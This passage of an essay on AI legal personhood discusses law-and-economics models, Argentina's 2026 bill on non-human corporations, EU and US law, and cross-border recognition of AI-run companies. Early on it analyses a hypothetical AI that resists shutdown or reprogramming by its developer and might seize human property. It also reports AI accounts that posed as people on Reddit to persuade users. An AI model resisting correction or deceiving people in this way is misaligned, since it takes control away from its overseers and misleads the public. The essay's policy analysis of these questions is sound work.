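Salib and Goldstein start from the current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A developer will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, and the AI will have reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise never to switch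 it off would be hard to believe.

Trade could change the calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 2 from peace, 3 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 1 from a fight and 0 from staying peaceful when attacked. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. If enforceable contracts raise the value of peace to 7, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so the contracts make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

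The argument depends on humans still having something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think this could last longer than many expect, since even an AI that is better at everything might gain by leaving some work to humans. They concede that rights would not solve every problem. An AI that could simply take what humans own might do so, even if it could gain from trading with them.

They have also proposed the "A-corp" with Yonathan Arbel, another legal scholar. AIs would run this type of company, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Each official act would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace it to the company and its owners. The AIs would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid making it pay damages. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners, but would reconsider if it worked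 badly. The A-corp addresses Harari's complaint about missing humans better than Milei's plan does, though it would not fill the 490,000-dollar gap by itself.

Harari's broader fear is that humans will lose control once AIs have rights. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could let the authorities suspend a dangerous AI even if it had fundamental rights, as long as they stored it so that it could run again. The AIs they discuss would have much stronger rights than a company has, so an off-switch should be easier to justify for an AI with only commercial rights. But the legal power to switch off an AI would only work if someone could find all its copies.

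*The Rights Monster* (2026), by Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, makes copying central to its case against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre separate the rights an entity deserves because of what it is from the legal status companies have for practical reasons. On those rights, they argue that today's AIs are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be of the wrong kind. Someone could reject both claims and still accept their argument about companies.

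Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. In Markovic's description of the scenario, when a regulator pursues one company, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and founds new ones. Dissolution, the penalty Milei relies on, would then achieve very little. To prove intent, prosecutors might have to search millions or billions of documents recording the AIs' reasoning. The scenario is speculative, but human owners already use networks of shell companies, and AIs could run far more of them.

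They also expect AIs to use any rights they receive to press for more. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest a way to limit this by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. For example, a country could let an AI-run company own property and face lawsuits, but not fund political campaigns. This would require a new kind of company, because an AI running an ordinary American company could use all of that company's existing rights.

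Hoel and Aguirre propose that every company formed or doing business in a country should have a named person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. This would rule out ownerless AI companies while letting businesses use AI as much as they liked. But people might take money to pose as the responsible human, and Hoel and Aguirre admit they have no solution to this. They also have not worked out how far a country could restrict AI-run companies formed elsewhere.

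## Will other countries decide first?

Harari told the leaders at Davos to decide immediately because he thought they would lose the choice if they waited. If the law doesn't address the question, AIs start acting as persons anyway, as he said bots had done on social media. And once one country recognises AIs as legal persons, every other country has to let that country's AI companies in or shut them out.

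A government that does nothing is in effect refusing to recognise AIs as legal persons, because in nearly every legal system an AI is not a legal person until a legislature or a court makes it one. Harari is right to treat the question as urgent only if practice at home or law abroad can override that refusal.

### Bots on social media

Bots were taking part in politics on a large scale before governments had rules for them. Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Online Discussion*, estimated that about 400,000 bots produced a fifth of the election tweets they collected over five weeks. These bots had no legal status and needed only accounts, which the platforms handed out freely.

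California passed a disclosure law in September 2018, and it took effect the following July. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, more broadly requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI, starting in August 2026. Harari is right that the law came years after the practice.

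Still, the bots of 2016 were mostly simple programs that people ran for their own purposes. They were functional persons only in that readers mistook them for people. They show that a technology can spread while governments ignore it, but not that AIs making their own decisions had escaped human control.

A more recent case fits Harari's description better. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, some while posing as people such as a trauma counsellor, and persuaded many users. The forum already banned undisclosed AI comments, but the ban did little because the moderators didn't detect the experiment and learned of it only when the researchers told them.

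Some of the harm from waiting was permanent, because the 2016 election cannot be rerun without bots. But Twitter later suspended more than 70 million suspicious accounts in two months, the Washington Post reported in July 2018. Governments also kept the power to act. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, long after such accounts had become normal. By mid-January the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million of them, though many teenagers found ways round the ban.

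Legal personhood would be harder to take back than a social media account. Twitter can suspend a bot without owing it anything, but dissolving a company affects its creditors, tenants and any employees, and many constitutions protect its property. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter, because the charter was a contract. American states responded by reserving the power to amend or repeal the charters they granted afterwards. A country that wanted to experiment with AI companies could reserve the same power, or give its law an expiry date.

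So the social media precedent is a reason to regulate AIs' behaviour early, for instance through disclosure rules. It is a much weaker reason to decide quickly on legal personhood, because wrongly granting it would be harder to undo than wrongly refusing it.

### Companies formed abroad

The cross-border premise is stronger, because countries do recognise legal persons created elsewhere. Most countries, including the United States and Britain, look to the law of the place where a company was incorporated. If a company validly exists under Delaware law, an English court will treat it as existing and apply Delaware law to its internal affairs.

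Other countries have traditionally applied the law of a company's real seat, the place from which people run it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed this rule in 2008 in a case about a Swiss company with its headquarters in Germany. Because the company had not been formed under German law, the court treated it as a partnership, whose owners are liable for its debts. The rule would be awkward to apply to an AI-run company, because an AI that makes its decisions on servers in three countries has no obvious headquarters.

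Recognition is also a courtesy that a state can withhold. The US Supreme Court explained in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a corporation has no legal existence outside the state that created it, except where other states choose to recognise it. They usually do, but can refuse when recognition would offend their public policy. A 1956 Hague convention that would have made recognition more uniform never came into force.

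Harari's hypothetical case looks different under these rules. Suppose an AI runs a Delaware company that wants to take savings deposits from people in Germany. A 1954 treaty obliges Germany to recognise companies formed in the United States, and the Federal Court of Justice has applied it even to an American company run from Germany. Germany would therefore normally have to accept that the company exists and can sue. But the company would also need a banking licence to take deposits, and German law requires a deposit-taking bank to have at least two managers who are natural persons. Germany could turn down the application on that ground without rejecting the American financial system as a whole.

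Harari offered his audience only two options, letting in the AIs' financial products or cutting the country off. Licensing is a middle option. It works less well when the product is too complex for the regulator to understand, as in his hypothetical, or when customers buy online from a company with no local branch. A regulator can order banks to block the payments, but some buyers will use cryptocurrency instead.

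Much ordinary business needs no such licence. The same Delaware company could buy a warehouse in Hamburg or set up a German subsidiary. The subsidiary's managing director would have to be a natural person, but in the usual form of German private company the owners can give the director binding instructions, and these could come from the AI in Delaware. The AI would then be making the subsidiary's decisions even though Germany had not recognised any AI as a legal person.

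A harder case would arise if the United States recognised AIs themselves as legal persons, as Harari imagined, rather than companies run by them. Rules written for foreign companies would not obviously cover them. The nearest precedent is *Bumper Development Corporation v Commissioner of Police* (1991), in which a ruined Hindu temple in Tamil Nadu claimed a bronze statue of Shiva that had turned up in London. English law does not treat temples as legal persons, but the Court of Appeal let this one sue because Indian law did. The temple had a human representative, which an AI might lack, but the case shows that a country can end up dealing with kinds of legal persons it never created.

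Harari's premise is strongest inside unions of states. Under a series of rulings that began with *Centros* (1999), EU members must generally accept companies formed in other EU countries, even when the founders chose the country to avoid stricter rules at home. If one member state created companies run by AIs, the others would need a strong justification for rejecting them. The US Constitution similarly limits how far American states can obstruct business from other states. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would therefore affect Utah more than Argentina's bill would affect Germany.

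Political pressure can also make countries do things the law does not require. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, although Canada had every legal right to keep the tax. A country that refused American AI companies might face the same pressure, and that possibility supports Harari's warning better than anything in company law.

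### Argentina's bill

Argentina is the best test so far of how quickly one country can decide for the others. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a reform of the General Companies Law on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The AI provisions are one part of a much larger bill, which mainly aims to let shareholders write their own rules instead of following the fixed structures of the 1972 law.

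Milei presented the idea a few days later in a Financial Times article. He offered AI companies low taxes, no regulation of AI, and a new legal category, the non-human corporation. Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, contributed to the article. RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) gives its title as "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself" and its date as 3 June. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* dates it to 4 June, so it probably appeared online the evening before it was printed.

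The Buenos Aires Times quotes Milei's promise to spare AI "the burden of premature and misguided regulation", and his hope that Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail. Milei wanted companies to move to Argentina because its law would allow what other countries' laws did not, which is the kind of competition between states that Harari feared. In his reply, republished in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari pointed out that such companies could take part in international trade, so other countries would soon encounter them.

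The bill is more cautious than the article. It would create two new forms of company. An automated company (*sociedad automatizada*) operates through AI systems and needs no employees. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, follows rules written in software and recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The bill would allow a DAO to operate wholly or partly on its own.

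But even the DAO would need people in two roles, according to legal analyses of the draft reported in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A human legal representative has to act for the organisation whenever a person's signature is required. A human promoter, who sets the organisation up, has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

These requirements are weaker than they sound. A representative who signs for the organisation need not control what it does. If the promoter's liability covers only obligations arising at formation, it would not help someone the organisation harmed three years later. The draft therefore gives humans a limited role and leaves the AI to run the company, which is close to what Milei promised and what Harari objected to.

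### The debate in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee opened its debate on 24 June, chaired by Nadia Márquez, a senator from Milei's party. Sturzenegger defended the non-human companies there, saying there was no reason to think they would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). His argument puts the burden of proof on the critics, although nobody has run such a company long enough to supply evidence either way. The bill drew objections over liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

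The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the government's senators revived it (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026) and the committee resumed its hearings. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes the automated company as among the most disputed points and reports a heated exchange between Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, and Nissen, a specialist in company law.

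About a week later Bullrich conceded, telling the committee that her bloc wanted to make responsibility for automated companies "mucho más pétrea" (much more rock-solid). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that the change would rule out a company with no human participation.

Bullrich's change would close the gap only if the drafters used her first wording, which referred to responsible natural persons. El Día describes the requirement as a natural or legal person, and Bullrich also explained that the company's management would need at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, and an AI might run that company too. Unless the final text requires a natural person somewhere in the chain, two automated companies could each serve as the responsible person for the other.

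The government was still negotiating at the end of August. Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, reported that the company reform was still under consideration after the Senate had delayed several of Sturzenegger's other projects, and that the changes were meant to win votes. The reform was still a bill a month later. In ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, experts said the plan would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity.

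The reform is easy to confuse with another Milei bill, the "Súper RIGI", which has made more progress. That bill offers tax, customs and currency benefits for large investments in new industries, including technology (La Brújula 24, *El Gobierno oficializó las sesiones extraordinarias*, 2026). It does not create non-human corporations. The lower house has passed it, and in September senators expected to amend it and send it back (Ybarra, *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado*, 2026).

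The agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions in December 2026 includes the Súper RIGI but not the company reform, according to the full list in Política Argentina's *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress can deal only with subjects the president puts before it in these sessions, so neither chamber can pass the reform before the new year unless Milei adds it. Ordinary sessions do not begin until March.

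As of early December, Argentina has not created a non-human corporation, and the bill has probably not left the Senate. Six months of debate led to a promise of more human responsibility than the original draft contained. Argentina is only one country, its president lacks a majority of his own in the Senate, and a legislature such as Delaware's could move faster. But other governments have been able to read the bill, hear the objections and prepare a response, so Argentina has not yet made the decision for them.

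### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The European Parliament considered a similar idea nine years earlier and then abandoned it. In a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding and gave robots no rights.

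In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that manufacturers might use it to escape liability. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission also found no need to give such systems legal personality, because existing persons could be held liable for the harm the systems caused. An electronic person would also have to own assets before a victim could collect compensation from it.

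The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution on civil liability for AI that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. EU lawmakers have since placed legal responsibility on the companies that make and use AI. A 2024 directive extends manufacturers' strict liability to software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

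On Harari's argument, a government that hesitates will find that someone else has settled the matter. In this case, the European Parliament hesitated for three years, which gave it time to find a better answer to its original problem. AI was far less capable then, and no large economy was offering an alternative, so a similar delay might do more harm today. The Parliament's 2020 statement is also not a ban, so a member state could still create an AI-run company under its own law, and EU company rules would help such companies spread.

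### American laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Its law provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023, North Dakota excluded the same things from its general legal definition of a person, which still includes organisations.

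Utah's more detailed law of 2024 forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers land, plants, animals, the weather, objects in space and bodies of water, which would include a river like the one Harari mentions. This list suggests that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of nature as about AI.

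All three laws would stop a court from treating an AI as the owner of a bank account, but none would clearly stop an AI from controlling an ordinary company. The company is the legal person, and these laws don't apply to companies. They would not affect Bayern's company with no members, if his scheme works at all. Nor would they stop a Delaware company with an AI manager from suing in a Utah court, because the court would only need to recognise the company.

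Utah's ban on AI personhood is narrow. A year before passing it, the legislature let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as legal entities with limited liability, and the ban did not repeal that law. A DAO's members are normally people, but its software can carry out their decisions automatically.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of any company. On paper, the ban on management roles would rule out the AI chief executive that Harari worries about, though a human manager who approved whatever an AI recommended would still comply.
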